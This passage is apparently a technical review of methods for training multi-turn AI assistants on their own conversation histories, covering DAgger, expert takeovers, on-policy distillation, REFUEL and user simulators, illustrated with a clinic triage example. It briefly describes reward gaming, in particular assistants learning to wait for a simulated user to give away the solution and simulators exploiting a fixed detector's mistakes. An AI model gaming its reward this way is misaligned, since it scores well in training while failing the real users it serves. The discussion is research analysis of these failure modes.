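Call the policies π₁ … π_N, where πᵢ holds the conversations of round i. Let ℓᵢ(π) be the loss of a policy π on the histories from round i, measured so that it is never below the rate of disagreement with the demonstrator. Since πᵢ produced those histories itself, its own p′ is at most ℓᵢ(πᵢ). Each new policy fits the data from all earlier rounds. Under the conditions below, this keeps the average loss close to that of the best single policy anyone could have picked after seeing every round:

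(1/N) × the sum over i from 1 to N of ℓᵢ(πᵢ) ≤ ε + γ

where ε is that best policy's average loss, and γ, the average regret, shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/N. At least one of the N policies does no worse than their average, so its p′ is at most ε + γ and its extra cost at most u × H × (ε + γ). If the number of rounds grows roughly in proportion to u × H, the part due to γ stays constant, and the rest grows only in proportion to H.

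This requires u to stay small no matter how long the conversation is, so the demonstrator must be able to recover from the assistant's mistakes within a few turns. A single policy must also be able to match her on all the collected histories. If her corrections depend on a patient record that the assistant cannot see, ε stays large no matter how many rounds the developer runs.

The proof also assumes a strongly convex loss, which curves upwards everywhere and has a single lowest point. The simple models in the two games fit this assumption, but the loss of a large language model does not. If each round collects only a few conversations, the basic analysis needs a number of rounds that grows with u²H², although Ross and colleagues expect that a finer analysis would need fewer. The theorem is therefore a reason to try the method on a language model, but it does not guarantee that the method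 will work.

### Letting a stronger model take over

*Imitation Learning for Multi-Turn LM Agents via On-Policy Expert Corrections* (Lauffer, Deng and colleagues, 2025) adapts DAgger to language models that repair faulty software. These models read files, edit code and run commands, sometimes for 80 turns. In such work, researchers often call the model being trained the "student" and the stronger model it learns from the "teacher" or "expert".

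An on-policy expert correction begins with the student model working on the task. At a random turn between 0 and 30, the teacher model takes over and works to the end. The teacher reads the whole history, with nothing to indicate that another model wrote the earlier steps. The developers then run the software's tests and keep only the attempts that pass. They mask the student's steps in training, so the student learns only from the teacher's.

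Lauffer and colleagues also measured how far apart the student's and teacher's histories were. They collected 50 runs from each model on ten randomly chosen problems and used another model to convert the history at each turn into a list of numbers. They then computed the Fréchet distance between the student's and the teacher's lists, which is zero when both have the same average and spread. The distance dipped until about turn 10, rose sharply until about turn 30, and kept rising after that. Separate samples of the teacher's runs stayed close to one another throughout.

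The students in this measurement had already trained on the teacher's recorded runs, so copying alone had not prevented the drift. Some of the distance may be harmless, because every turn also adds more of each model's own style to the history. The measurement also used a small sample of ten problems.

The larger student, with 32 billion parameters, solved these shares of SWE-bench Verified, a test of 500 real software problems:

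| Further training | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| None | 31.2% |
| 3,000 runs by the teacher alone | 36.0% |
| 961 takeovers and 961 runs by the teacher alone | 39.0% |
| 961 takeovers and 2,000 runs by the teacher alone | 40.0% |

With about 2,000 training runs in total, the model trained on the mixture with takeovers solved 23 more problems than the model trained on the teacher's runs alone, a gain of 4.6 percentage points. The standard error of that difference would be about 3 points if the two models had been tested on separate samples of 500 problems. They were tested on the same problems, which should make the comparison more precise, but the gain is still only moderately certain. A smaller student improved by a similar proportion.

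Masking was essential for the larger student. When Lauffer and colleagues also trained it on its own steps before the handover, its score fell from 40.0% to 31.8%, nearly cancelling the gain, even though all of those attempts had succeeded. Leaving in attempts with long repetitions, such as 20 file-reading commands in a row, lowered the score to 36.4%, although such attempts made up less than 4% of the takeovers. An attempt's success is therefore weak evidence that every step in it is worth copying.

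The method also discards any attempt that the student finishes before the handover. In the clinic, the assistant's main mistake is finishing too early, so if the nurse takes over at a random turn, many conversations will end in premature advice before she can prevent it. She should therefore be able to step in whenever the assistant is about to give advice.

### Grading the assistant's own text

A teacher can also grade the student's replies without writing any. In on-policy distillation, as *Miles v0.1* (2026) describes it, the student writes a reply and the teacher computes how probable it would have found each token. The signal for a token x is

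log π_student(x) − log π_teacher(x)

Suppose the student begins its advice with a token that it gave a probability of 0.6 and the teacher gave 0.1. The signal is log 6, or about 1.8, so training makes the token less likely. If the student gave the first token of a question a probability of 0.05 and the teacher gave it 0.5, the signal is about −2.3, and training makes the token more likely.

This signal, averaged over what the student writes, equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the student to the teacher. One sampled token gives an unbiased estimate of that divergence, according to *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026). In Christiano's robot example, the divergence in this direction favoured a robot that always fails over one that succeeds slowly. On-policy distillation can therefore discourage the student from a modest plan it could carry out, because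 the teacher would never have chosen that plan.

A nurse cannot state the probability of every token, so the teacher has to be a model. The teacher must usually use the same tokenizer as the student, though *Breaking the Tokenizer Barrier* (2026) extends the method to models from different families. The clinic could fine-tune a larger model on the nurse's logs and use it as the teacher. But that model would have just as few examples of four-fact openings to learn from, so its grades on them would depend on its earlier training.

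Several groups doubt a teacher's grades late in a long task. *TCOD* (2026) reports that the teacher gives the student's text lower probabilities with each turn, and takes this as a sign that the student has reached situations where the teacher is unreliable. It therefore trains on short stretches first and gradually lengthens them. *On-Policy Distillation with Curriculum Turn-level Guidance for Multi-turn Agents* (2026) has the teacher take some of the turns early in training, and *SAGE-OPD* (2026) applies the teacher's grades only at selected turns. However, a low probability shows only that the teacher would have written something else, and the teacher's judgement of what to do next could still be sound.

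Zhao and Yu (2026), in *Capable Teacher, Myopic Scorer*, tested this by letting the teacher act in simulated household tasks, online shopping and science experiments. They picked the turns where an untrained student departed most from the teacher and had the teacher take over eight times from each. The teacher finished 44.2% of the household tasks from there, compared with the student's 39.9%. The figures were 10.2% and 6.1% for shopping, and 27.5% and 18.6% for science. Zhao and Yu conclude that the student had not drifted beyond what the teacher could handle. Most takeovers still failed, so it is safer to conclude that the teacher remained somewhat better than the student.

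Zhao and Yu attribute the main fault to the grading. One more search looks reasonable on its own, so the teacher doesn't mark it down, but these tasks allow only 15 or 30 turns. A student trained on the grades ran out of turns in about a third of the household and science tasks and in more than half of the shopping tasks. To fix this, Zhao and Yu showed the teacher one of its own successful takeovers while it graded the student's text. They then trained a copy of the teacher to give the same grades without seeing the takeover.

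The repaired teacher raised the success rate of a 4-billion-parameter student from 65.8% to 81.9% on household tasks, from 34.6% to 55.9% on shopping and from 34.6% to 47.8% on science. Each result comes from a single training run, but the repair also beat three other methods in all twelve combinations of teacher, student and environment. In the clinic, someone grading replies one at a time might similarly approve each further question until the patient gives up.

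### Comparing two continuations

*Regressing the Relative Future* (Gao, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) introduced REFUEL, a method that judges a reply by how the rest of the conversation goes. The current assistant talks with a simulated user up to a randomly chosen turn. From that shared history h, it samples two replies, y and y′, and continues each conversation to its end. A reward model, trained to score conversations, gives the two complete conversations the scores r and r′.

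Users can respond in many ways, so the difference r − r′ is a noisy but unbiased estimate of how much better y is than y′ when the current assistant continues the conversation. Training then looks for a new policy π, starting from the current policy πₜ, for which

(1/η) × [log(π(y | h)/πₜ(y | h)) − log(π(y′ | h)/πₜ(y′ | h))] ≈ r − r′

by minimising the squared difference between the two sides. The constant η sets the size of the change. Suppose the clinic's assistant asks when the symptom began in one continuation, which scores 0.8, and gives its advice at once in the other, which scores 0.3. With η = 1, training aims to multiply the odds of asking rather than advising by e^0.5, or about 1.65. In the next round, the updated assistant produces the histories, so its training keeps up with the conversations it now has.

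Gao and colleagues compared REFUEL with REBEL, a method for single replies that uses the same kind of loss. All versions started from the same model with 8 billion parameters. GPT-4 judged how often each version's conversation was better than the starting model's, on 500 test prompts:

| What the assistant trained on | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 | Turn 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last reply only, recorded histories and replies | 51.6% | 46.0% | 45.4% | 48.4% | 42.2% |
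| Last reply only, recorded histories, new replies | 60.0% | 51.2% | 51.6% | 46.4% | 48.4% |
| Last reply only, its own conversations | 55.2% | 51.6% | 54.2% | 52.4% | 57.8% |
| Any reply, recorded histories, new continuations | 58.3% | 53.2% | 53.8% | 51.0% | 54.6% |
| REFUEL: any reply, its own conversations | 55.2% | 53.4% | 58.8% | 57.2% | 58.6% |

The last four rows show the effects of two changes separately. Replacing recorded histories with the assistant's own adds about 2.5 points to the average win rate, whether training covers the last reply or any reply. Extending training from the last reply to any reply adds about as much. The benefit appears late in the conversation, while training on recorded histories did better on the first turn. Each win rate has a standard error of about 2 points, so the overall pattern is more reliable than any single comparison. DPO, a widely used method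 for single replies, improved similarly, with its average rising from 45.8% when trained on recorded histories and replies to 53.7% when trained on the assistant's own conversations.

The same model played the user in training and testing, so part of the gain may come from adapting to that one simulated user. In another experiment, Gao and colleagues fixed the users' questions in advance so that they didn't depend on the assistant's replies. REFUEL still had a higher win rate than the best single-turn version on two datasets, 82.8% to 80.2% on one and 79.6% to 73.4% on the other. The assistant can therefore gain from practice with its own earlier replies even if users don't react to them.

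REFUEL can learn only from replies that the assistant sometimes gives. Its performance guarantee includes a factor equal to the square root of the largest ratio between the probability that a better policy gives a reply and the probability that the current assistant gives it. If a good policy would ask a third question 90% of the time and the assistant asks it 0.1% of the time, that factor is at least 30. A correction from the nurse supplies the question, so it makes sense to train on her corrections first and use REFUEL to compare continuations once the assistant sometimes asks it.

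### One reply or the rest of the conversation

Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, compared correction turn by turn with a complete takeover, again on software problems. In the turn-by-turn version, the teacher writes its own action at every turn as the training target. With probability β, the system carries out the teacher's action, and otherwise the student's. The developers lower β towards zero over the rounds. In the takeover version, the student works alone up to some turn and the teacher finishes. On the 466 problems of SWE-bench Verified that their system could run, two students solved:

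| Training method | 4 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| Copying the teacher's successful runs | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| On-policy distillation | 23.4% | 26.2% |
| Takeover by the teacher | 24.5% | 27.3% |
| Turn-by-turn mixture | 27.3% | 29.8% |

Both students did best with the turn-by-turn mixture. It beat takeovers by 2.8 and 2.5 points, about one standard error each, so the ranking of those two methods is uncertain. Its lead over plain copying is clearer. Li and colleagues also measured the smaller student's divergence from the teacher on the student's own histories. With plain copying, the divergence fell from about 0.27 to 0.10, then rose to 0.126 as training continued, whereas with either kind of correction it stayed near 0.10.

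Mixing in the teacher's turns helps a weak student early in training, when its own attempts are seldom useful. After 3,000 training examples, a student trained on the mixture solved 20 of 100 test problems, while one trained with on-policy distillation solved 13. But the teacher's turns also change the conversation histories. If the nurse takes each turn with a 10% probability, about 35% of ten-turn conversations contain none of her turns. The rest are conversations the assistant would not have had alone, which is why DAgger requires her average share of turns to approach zero.

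For the clinic, the advantage of a takeover is that one conversation can provide both missing questions and advice based on all eight facts. If the nurse steps in before the assistant gives its advice, she can ask when the symptom began, read the answer and then ask about existing illnesses. Written corrections are easier to organise because she can add them the next day. They also cover every reply, including those that a takeover would have prevented.

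### Who should correct

The demonstrator is the natural choice to correct the assistant's replies if the goal is to reproduce her judgement, but her time is limited. With 200 conversations of five replies each, she would judge 1,000 replies per round, which takes about 17 hours at one minute each. The clinic could save time by having her write a new reply only where she disagrees and counting the other replies as correct. She should see only what the assistant sees, for the reasons given in the previous section.

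*A Survey on Dialog Management* (2020) describes two other ways to use an expert's time. In one, the system proposes four replies to a customer service expert, who sends one or writes another. In the other, the system asks a human teacher only when its certainty about its next step is low. This second method could miss the clinic assistant's mistakes, because the nurse always gave advice after two questions and the assistant may be very certain that it should do the same. The nurse should therefore also review a random sample of the assistant's confident replies.

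A stronger model can correct thousands of conversations cheaply. Takeovers and turn-by-turn corrections need only the stronger model's text, as Li and colleagues point out, so they work with commercial models whose probabilities are not available. However, the student then learns that model's standard for a good consultation. The clinic can have the nurse and the model correct the same hundred conversations, and use the model only for the kinds of reply where their corrections usually agree.

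Users know things that an expert can't learn from a transcript. In *Dialogue Learning with Human Teaching and Feedback* (2018), after each turn an expert user corrected the system's record of what the user wanted, and the developers retrained the system on the corrected dialogues, as in DAgger. Patients could correct a wrongly recorded temperature this way, but they can't say which advice a nurse would have given.

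Users can also judge a whole conversation. In *Adversarial Learning of Task-Oriented Neural Dialog Models*, Liu and Lane (2018) trained a restaurant assistant with a program that scored how closely its dialogues resembled successful ones. As the assistant changed, the program could give good dialogues low scores because they differed from its examples of success. In simulation, adding dialogues that received positive feedback to those examples raised the assistant's success rate, even when feedback arrived only 10% or 20% of the time. A patient's approval is weaker evidence of success, since a patient may be pleased with advice based on only six facts.

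### How many rounds to run

The number of rounds varied widely between experiments. Ross and colleagues ran 20, while Lauffer and colleagues trained each student once on a fixed set of takeovers and acknowledge that the student's part of those takeovers becomes outdated as the student improves. REFUEL's average win rate was 56.3% after one round and 56.6% after two, so almost all of the measured gain came from the first round.

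The developer can decide whether to run another round by measuring p′, the rate at which the demonstrator disagrees with the current assistant, from her corrections to the newest conversations before each retraining. If that rate has stopped falling, another round of the same size will probably add little. The best policy to keep may also come from an earlier round. Disagreements about when to end the conversation are worth counting separately, because when the assistant ends a conversation too early, any mistakes it would have made later go unrecorded.

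### What the transcript leaves out

A nurse who corrects a transcript afterwards reads only what the patient chose to tell the assistant. If the patient left out when the symptom began, she can replace the advice with a question about it. The next message in the transcript is still the patient's response to the original advice. The assistant can learn from her correction to ask, but neither she nor the assistant can learn whether this patient would have given a date, ignored the question or left.

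The nurse may also fail to notice that anything is missing. She can easily check the eight facts against a list, but a patient who would have told a nurse about tablets they stopped taking last week may list only current medicines for the assistant. The transcript then looks complete, and the nurse approves advice that she would not have given the same patient in person. Further training on such approvals makes the mistake more likely.

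In 2018, *Dialogue Learning with Human Teaching and Feedback* identified the system's mistakes and deviations in the user's behaviour as the two causes of unfamiliar histories. Each round of DAgger includes users' new behaviour because it contains what they wrote to the current assistant. The results on software problems don't test how well this works, because a file has the same contents whichever model opens it.

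A takeover produces real answers, but they depend on who the patient thinks is asking. If the clinic announces that a nurse has joined, the patient may start writing as they would to a nurse. In the online experiment by Gnewuch and colleagues, people wrote longer messages when they saw such a notice, although the replies they received were the same. An assistant trained on these conversations would learn to expect answers that it may not get on its own. A stronger model that takes over as the same assistant avoids this problem, because the patient is still writing to a machine.

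The clinic can also ask patients for all eight facts on a form after the conversation. The form shows the nurse what they left out, so she can judge the advice properly, but it doesn't show whether they would have given the same facts if the assistant had asked in the chat. Continuing an old transcript past the nurse's correction without the patient means inventing the patient's answer, which is what a user simulator does.

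## Training with simulated users

A user simulator writes user replies that are missing from the recorded conversations. For example, when the assistant asks about existing illnesses, the simulator writes what a patient might reply, and the conversation continues. The assistant can then practise on conversations it has helped to produce, including ones that go wrong, without giving bad advice to real patients.

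This kind of training needs more conversations than people could reasonably provide. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Joseph Suh and colleagues trained small assistants by reinforcement learning. One run used about 100,000 simulated conversations and took three days on eight graphics processors.

The assistant may adapt to the simulator's habits instead of people's. Wang and colleagues' second theorem puts an upper limit on the damage from unrealistic users, and this limit grows with the square of the conversation's length.

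### Two kinds of simulator

The more common kind is a general language model that the developer instructs to play a user, which requires no logs. Shirley Wu and colleagues used one in CollabLLM, a training method they published in 2025. Their prompt, which Suh and colleagues reprint, includes a description of the task, the user's full request or a reference answer, and the conversation so far. It instructs the model to stay in character, make occasional mistakes and save effort by starting with vague or incomplete requests, so that the assistant has to ask for the rest.

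Suh and colleagues tested three versions of such a role-player. The basic version writes every user message itself. The second begins each conversation with a real opening message from *WildChat* and writes only the later ones. The third also draws a personality at random, such as an impatient user who writes a few words at a time.

A learned simulator is a language model fine-tuned on the user's side of real logs. The training is ordinary supervised fine-tuning, except that the loss covers the user's messages and the assistant's replies serve only as input. Suh and colleagues used about 269,000 English conversations from *WildChat*. They had another model summarise what each user wanted, and they put this summary at the start of the input to give the simulator a goal. They also added an end-of-conversation marker after the last exchange so the simulator could learn when users leave.

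Both kinds of simulator receive information that the assistant doesn't have. A simulated user needs a goal to stay on topic, but if it has all the information from the start, it can easily reveal too much too soon. The summary may even include wishes that the real user expressed only in a later message.

### The training loop

In the experiments by Suh and colleagues, each round of training has these steps:

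1. The program draws user goals from the logs, usually with the real opening messages.
2. The assistant replies, the simulator responds, and they take turns until the simulator ends the conversation or they reach five exchanges.
3. The program runs five such conversations from each starting point. They differ because both models choose their words partly at random.
4. Two other language models read each complete conversation and the user's goal, and score the assistant's helpfulness from 0 to 10. The average of the two scores is the reward.
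5. Training makes the assistant's replies more likely if their conversation scored above its group's average, and less likely if it scored below.
6. The updated assistant starts the next round with new goals.

Step 5 uses a method called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). In its usual form, a conversation with reward r gets the weight

A = (r − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

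If five conversations score 8, 6, 6, 5 and 5, their average is 6 and their standard deviation about 1.1. The first gets a weight of about 1.8, the next two get 0, and the last two get −0.9. Every reply in a conversation receives the same weight, so a good question gets a negative weight if the rest of that conversation goes badly. The benefit of asking it becomes clear only over many conversations.

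The comparison is fair only if the simulated users in a group are alike. If one of the five were impatient and the others weren't, the scores would partly reflect the users' personalities. Suh and colleagues therefore gave all the simulated users in a group the same personality.

CollabLLM instead rewards each reply according to its expected effect on the rest of the conversation. REFUEL, described in the previous section, has a similar aim.

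For the clinic, the reward could be the number of facts the assistant has when it gives its advice. If the assistant happens to ask a third question, the simulated patient can answer it, and the reward rises.

### Which simulator helps real users

To find out whether the choice of simulator matters to people, Suh and colleagues recruited 283 participants online to write a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement with an assistant's help. Two anonymous assistants replied side by side. At each of at least five turns, the participant chose the better reply, and the conversation continued from it. The assistants all started from the same model with 3 billion parameters. One had no further training, one had trained with the basic role-player, and one with the learned simulator. Counting ties as half a win, the results were:

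| Comparison | Share of wins for the first | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with role-player, against untrained | 50.6% | 46.5–54.9% |
| Trained with learned simulator, against untrained | 58.1% | 54.3–61.8% |
| Trained with learned simulator, against role-player | 57.3% | 53.4–61.1% |

Training with the basic role-player brought no detectable benefit to people, while training with the learned simulator brought a moderate one. The learned simulator's advantage tended to grow in later turns, although the intervals for individual turns are wide.

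The side-by-side design may understate the difference. Both assistants always continued from the reply the participant preferred, so neither had to continue a conversation made up entirely of its own replies. The choice of tasks probably overstates the difference, because the learned simulator helps most with writing. On WildBench, assistants write the last reply in each of 1,024 recorded conversations, and the replies are checked against a list of requirements. In creative writing, the share of requirements met was 12.9 percentage points higher for the assistant trained with the learned simulator than for the one trained with the basic role-player. The gap was 11.8 points in role-playing and 10.2 in editing, with no significant difference in mathematics or coding. Suh and colleagues suggest that success in those two subjects depends mostly on solving the problem and less on the exchange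 with the user.

Participants also never tried the better role-players, or an assistant trained by reinforcement learning on recorded histories without a simulator. Suh and colleagues compared these only in automatic tests. In the last two columns of the table below, language models scored each assistant from 0 to 100 after it had talked to the simulator named at the top.

| Assistant trained with | Wins against the untrained assistant on WildBench | Score with the basic role-player | Score with the learned simulator |
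|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | – | 68.5 | 60.9 |
| Basic role-player | 55.4% | 88.5 | 72.9 |
| Role-player, real opening messages | 59.9% | 87.6 | 78.2 |
| The same, with random personalities | 61.3% | 87.6 | 80.3 |
| Learned simulator | 68.4% | 88.7 | 82.5 |
| Recorded histories, no simulator | 67.9% | 87.8 | 80.9 |

All the trained assistants look equally good when they are tested with the basic role-player. A developer who used that simulator for both training and testing would see a 20-point gain and have no reason to suspect that real users would notice no improvement.

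The last row weakens the case for simulators in general. Training on recorded histories did better on WildBench than training with any role-player, and it tied with the learned simulator, winning 49.3% of their direct comparisons. Suh and colleagues point out that WildBench favours training on histories, because the test also consists of writing one reply to a recorded history. When the assistants held whole conversations, the one trained with the learned simulator scored higher with every simulated user than the one trained on histories. But its lead was only 0.9 to 2.2 points, and the judges were the same kind of language models that had supplied its rewards. Without a comparison by people, it is uncertain how much simulated conversations add when good logs of users talking to a machine already exist.

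Making the simulator larger helped only if it had learned from real users. With the most varied role-player, replacing the 14-billion-parameter model with a newer 32-billion-parameter one raised the trained assistant's win rate against the untrained assistant from 61.3% to 63.3%, a difference that could be due to chance. With the simulator that had learned from real users, the same increase in size raised the win rate from 68.4% to 75.0%. A stronger general model writes more fluently, but that doesn't necessarily make it more like real users, who often write less fluently.

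### Customers who are too easy

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compares simulated and real customers in more detail. It uses tau-bench, a test in which an AI agent handles requests to an airline or an online shop, and a language model normally plays the customer. For the comparison, 451 people in the United States and 31 simulators played the same customers from the same written instructions. The people covered 165 tasks, and GPT-5.2 was the agent in every conversation.

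The agent completed 63.6% of the tasks with people. With most of the general-purpose simulators it completed more, up to 77.8%. Some of the reasons appear in the customers' messages. These are the shares of messages with each feature, for people and for one typical simulator:

| Feature of the message | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| A polite expression such as "please" | 15.3% | 49.0% |
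| An expression of uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| A change of plan or an alternative request | 8.4% | 19.1% |

When the agent asked for a name, a postcode and an order number, the person playing the customer typed only the name and postcode. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, wrote full sentences and explained that it didn't remember the order number. It finished in three turns, while the person took eight. In another task, the agent looked up the wrong booking. The person curtly repeated that it was wrong, while GPT-4o apologised and asked for help.

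An assistant trained with such customers gets little practice at asking for missing details or recognising from a two-word message that something has gone wrong. This would be especially bad for the clinic, whose assistant already asks too few questions.

Simulated users can also supply the reward by rating the assistant after the conversation. Zhou and colleagues had both people and language models fill in the same questionnaire. GPT-5.1 rated the agent higher than people did, by 55% of the scale's length for how human it seemed and by 18% for overall performance. It also gave higher ratings for willingness to use the agent again. Its ratings were slightly lower than people's only for whether the agent had completed the task. Training on GPT-5.1's ratings would therefore reward the assistant for conversations that real users find stiff and tiring.

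An automatic check can replace the ratings, but its results often differ from people's judgments. The check in tau-bench compares the shop's or airline's database with the expected result. People judged 70.6% of the conversations that failed this check to be successful, and 33% of those that passed to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. Some of the disagreement may come from known errors in this version of tau-bench.

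A developer might tell the simulator to be less cooperative. Zhou and colleagues tried this with GPT-5-mini on 50 tasks, asking it to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty and show frustration after errors. The share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for people on the same tasks. But expressions of uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, compared with 6% for people, and messages expressing emotion became rarer. The agent's success rates also moved further from its rates with people. This was a small test of one prompt, but it suggests that correcting one habit by instruction can disturb others. The CollabLLM instructions already ask for vague, low-effort requests, yet people liked the assistant trained with the role-player that followed them no better than the untrained one.

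Learned simulators did not do well on tau-bench either. UserLM-8B, a model fine-tuned on the user side of *WildChat*, gave 4.8 names, numbers or other identifiers per message, while people gave 2.6. In some conversations it introduced itself as a customer service agent. Zhou and colleagues attribute the poor results of UserLM-8B and three other specialised models to difficulty following the long instructions for each customer. Suh and colleagues expected simulators trained on open-ended chat to have such trouble when playing a customer with a fixed task. If a clinic downloads a simulator trained on general conversations, its simulated patients may not behave like real ones.

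The people in this comparison were paid to play customers, and they read their customer's details on the screen instead of remembering them. A language model also filtered their conversations for quality, which may have removed some realistically careless ones. The difference between simulated users and real customers could be larger or smaller than the one measured.

### Interactive training with and without calibration

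Wang and colleagues tested the three approaches that their theorems compare. They used reinforcement learning to train a model with 4 billion parameters on recorded histories, in conversation with a prompted simulator, or in conversation with a "calibrated" simulator, which they had fine-tuned on example conversations. In one task the assistant helped a user edit a document, and in the other it helped a simulated student with a mathematics problem. The editing score, BLEU, measures how many short word sequences the final document shares with a reference text, on a scale from 0 to 100. The ranges are standard deviations over three repetitions.

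| Training | Editing (BLEU) | Mathematics (correct answers) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.2 ± 1.5 | 82.3% ± 0.6 |
| Recorded histories | 33.8 ± 1.8 | 85.0% ± 0.0 |
| Conversations with the prompted simulator | 26.1 ± 1.2 | 89.3% ± 3.4 |
| Conversations with the calibrated simulator | 34.6 ± 1.0 | 91.5% ± 1.3 |

In mathematics, both kinds of simulated conversation beat recorded histories, and the difference between the two simulators was smaller than the variation between repetitions with the prompted one. In editing, the prompted simulator made the assistant clearly worse than it was without training, and its conversations grew from about 2,500 tokens to 4,000. Calibration repaired this damage, but the result was too close to that of recorded histories to show an advantage over them.

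Wang and colleagues blame two habits of prompted simulators, which accept wrong answers and give away the correct solution too early. The reward in these experiments depended only on the final document or answer. A simulated user's praise therefore could not raise it directly, but the assistant could score well by repeating a solution the simulator had given away. Real users don't give away the solution, so an assistant that has learned to wait for it does badly in use.

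According to the paper's experimental details, a larger language model, Qwen3-235B, played the user in all the calibration conversations, 1,860 in mathematics and 16,028 in editing. No people took part, although the paper describes the calibration as aligning the simulator with human behaviour. The same model played the user in the final test and judged the answers in mathematics, so the calibrated simulator had learned to imitate the same user that the assistant would meet in the test. The results support the theorem's prediction that training works better when the simulated users resemble the users the assistant will later meet, but they are not evidence that this method makes an assistant better for people.

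The same table includes a version of CollabLLM that matched the untrained model's 82.3% in mathematics. Wang and colleagues trained that version on fixed conversations, so its result is weak evidence of how CollabLLM performs when trained with live simulated users.

### Training a simulator against a detector

A simulator fine-tuned on real users' messages tends to use a narrower vocabulary than the people it copies. In *DIAL*, Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2025) describe a way to correct this for simulated users of Ash, a mental health support chatbot made by Slingshot AI, where most of them worked. They fine-tuned a language model on up to 160,000 real users' sessions with the chatbot, then trained a second model, the discriminator, to detect simulated users.

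The discriminator reads a session and, after each user message, estimates the probability p that the user is real. The reward for message t is the change in the log-odds:

r = log[pₜ/(1 − pₜ)] − log[pₜ₋₁/(1 − pₜ₋₁)]

If a message raises the probability from 0.5 to 0.8, its reward is about 1.4. If the next message lowers it from 0.8 to 0.3, the reward is about −2.2. The program finds the messages with the highest and lowest rewards and samples eight alternatives for each. From these it forms pairs, each with one message that makes the session look more real and one that makes it look less real. DPO trains the simulator to prefer the first.

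After this update, Zhu and colleagues trained a new discriminator on sessions from the new simulator and repeated the process, three times in all. A simulator trained against one fixed discriminator could learn to exploit the discriminator's mistakes without becoming more realistic.

By the end, the discriminator's accuracy had fallen from nearly perfect to nearly chance, and the simulator had regained much of the variety in its vocabulary. The simulator also served its main purpose of revealing the chatbot's failures, some of which prompted models missed because they rarely played negative or resistant users. The rates of different failures with the trained simulator correlated strongly with those in real sessions, and comparisons between versions of the chatbot gave the same results as experiments with real users.

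Zhu and colleagues ran each configuration only once, and another language model identified the failures in both real and simulated sessions. They have not yet trained an assistant with the simulator. A simulator that exposes failures well should also be useful for training, but training is a harder test of it because the assistant keeps changing and will find the simulator's errors.

### Whose answers the simulator has learned

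A simulator trained on logs learns how users responded to the old demonstrator. Suppose the clinic trains one on the nurse's logs and it imitates her patients perfectly. Every simulated patient opens with six facts, because that is what they told her. The assistant asks its usual two questions, gives advice based on eight facts and receives the full reward. A third question could only make the conversation longer. After 100,000 simulated conversations, the assistant still asks two questions. Real patients open with four facts when they talk to it, so they still get advice based on six.

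This simulated practice can reduce policy-induced shift, but it builds user-response shift into training. The high reward makes the problem hard to notice because it looks like evidence that the assistant has learned to collect everything it needs.

A general model playing a patient doesn't copy the habits of the nurse's patients, but its own habits are no more reliable as a guide to how real patients will treat the assistant. If its instructions list eight facts, it may recite them all in the first message. If they tell it to hold some back, the developer has chosen how many, so the assistant will learn to handle the patients the developer imagined.

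Two of the four studies trained their simulators on people's conversations with machines. The users in *WildChat* were writing to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and those in *DIAL* to the chatbot the simulator was meant to test. Wang and colleagues used no people, and Zhou and colleagues used people's conversations with an agent only for comparison. None of the four studies trained a simulator on conversations between people and then tried the resulting assistant on users who knew they were talking to a machine, as the clinic would do.

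Using logs of people talking to a machine removes the largest part of the objection, though users may respond differently to the next model. Suh and colleagues looked for such an effect with a second learned simulator, trained on other *WildChat* conversations, mostly with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1-mini. The assistant trained with the first simulator scored 82.8 with the second and 82.5 with the first. This suggests that users' habits carried over well from one generation of models to the next. However, both sets of users came to the same free website, and both simulators may share faults from how they were built. The study with 283 people is better evidence, since they preferred the trained assistant to the untrained one even though it had never appeared in the logs. It shows that enough of the old users' behaviour carried over to be useful, but it doesn't measure how much was lost.

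The clinic can avoid simulating the opening message, which matters most, by starting each simulated conversation with one that a patient wrote for an AI assistant. Suh and colleagues likewise began every conversation with the learned simulator from a real opening message. The clinic can collect these openings in the experiment described in the section on measuring user changes. The simulator then has to predict only the later answers. Even this is hard for a simulator trained on the nurse's logs, because no patient in those logs gave four facts and then had to answer a third question.

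Some real conversations between patients and an assistant, supervised by a nurse, would fill that gap. If the clinic has logs of both kinds, it can label each conversation in the simulator's input with who the patient believed was answering. One simulator could then learn medical language and common complaints from the nurse's large set of logs, and how patients behave differently with an assistant from the smaller set. When training the assistant with the simulator, the clinic would always use the label for an assistant. This proposal is untested, and a small set of conversations may not be enough to teach the simulator the difference.

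A simulated patient also needs facts that it doesn't volunteer. A goal summarised from a log contains only what the real patient wrote. If the patient never mentioned the tablets they stopped taking last week, the simulator has no information about them and will invent an answer when the assistant asks. The form suggested in the previous section, which patients fill in after a conversation, solves part of this problem. It gives the simulator all eight facts, and the log shows which ones the patient mentioned only when asked.

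The simulator becomes less reliable as training changes the assistant, because the assistant's new replies lead to histories that the simulator's training data never contained. Suh and colleagues propose starting from recorded histories at every stage of a conversation and simulating only a few turns from there. If the simulator has a 5% chance per turn of responding as no real user would, about 23% of conversations contain such a response after five turns, but only about 10% after two. However, short simulations favour quick rewards. With two simulated turns after the opening message, the clinic's assistant could not ask four questions and then give its advice, so it would not discover that asking leads to a higher reward.

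### Checks on a simulator

Before training the assistant, the developer should compare the simulator with real users on conversations that the simulator has not learned from. For the clinic, these should be patients' conversations with an AI assistant. If the developer used the nurse's logs instead, the highest score would go to a simulator that copies how patients behave with the nurse.

To check how much simulated users reveal unasked, the developer can count the facts in each opening message and the facts that users add later without a question. Zhou and colleagues measure something similar with the number of identifiers per message, the length of the opening message and the share of a customer's words that fall in the first two messages. That last measure depends on the number of messages, so a customer who always writes ten words per message has written 67% of them after two of three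 messages, but only 25% after two of eight. Counting facts avoids this problem. If real patients give four facts and simulated patients give six, the simulator isn't ready.

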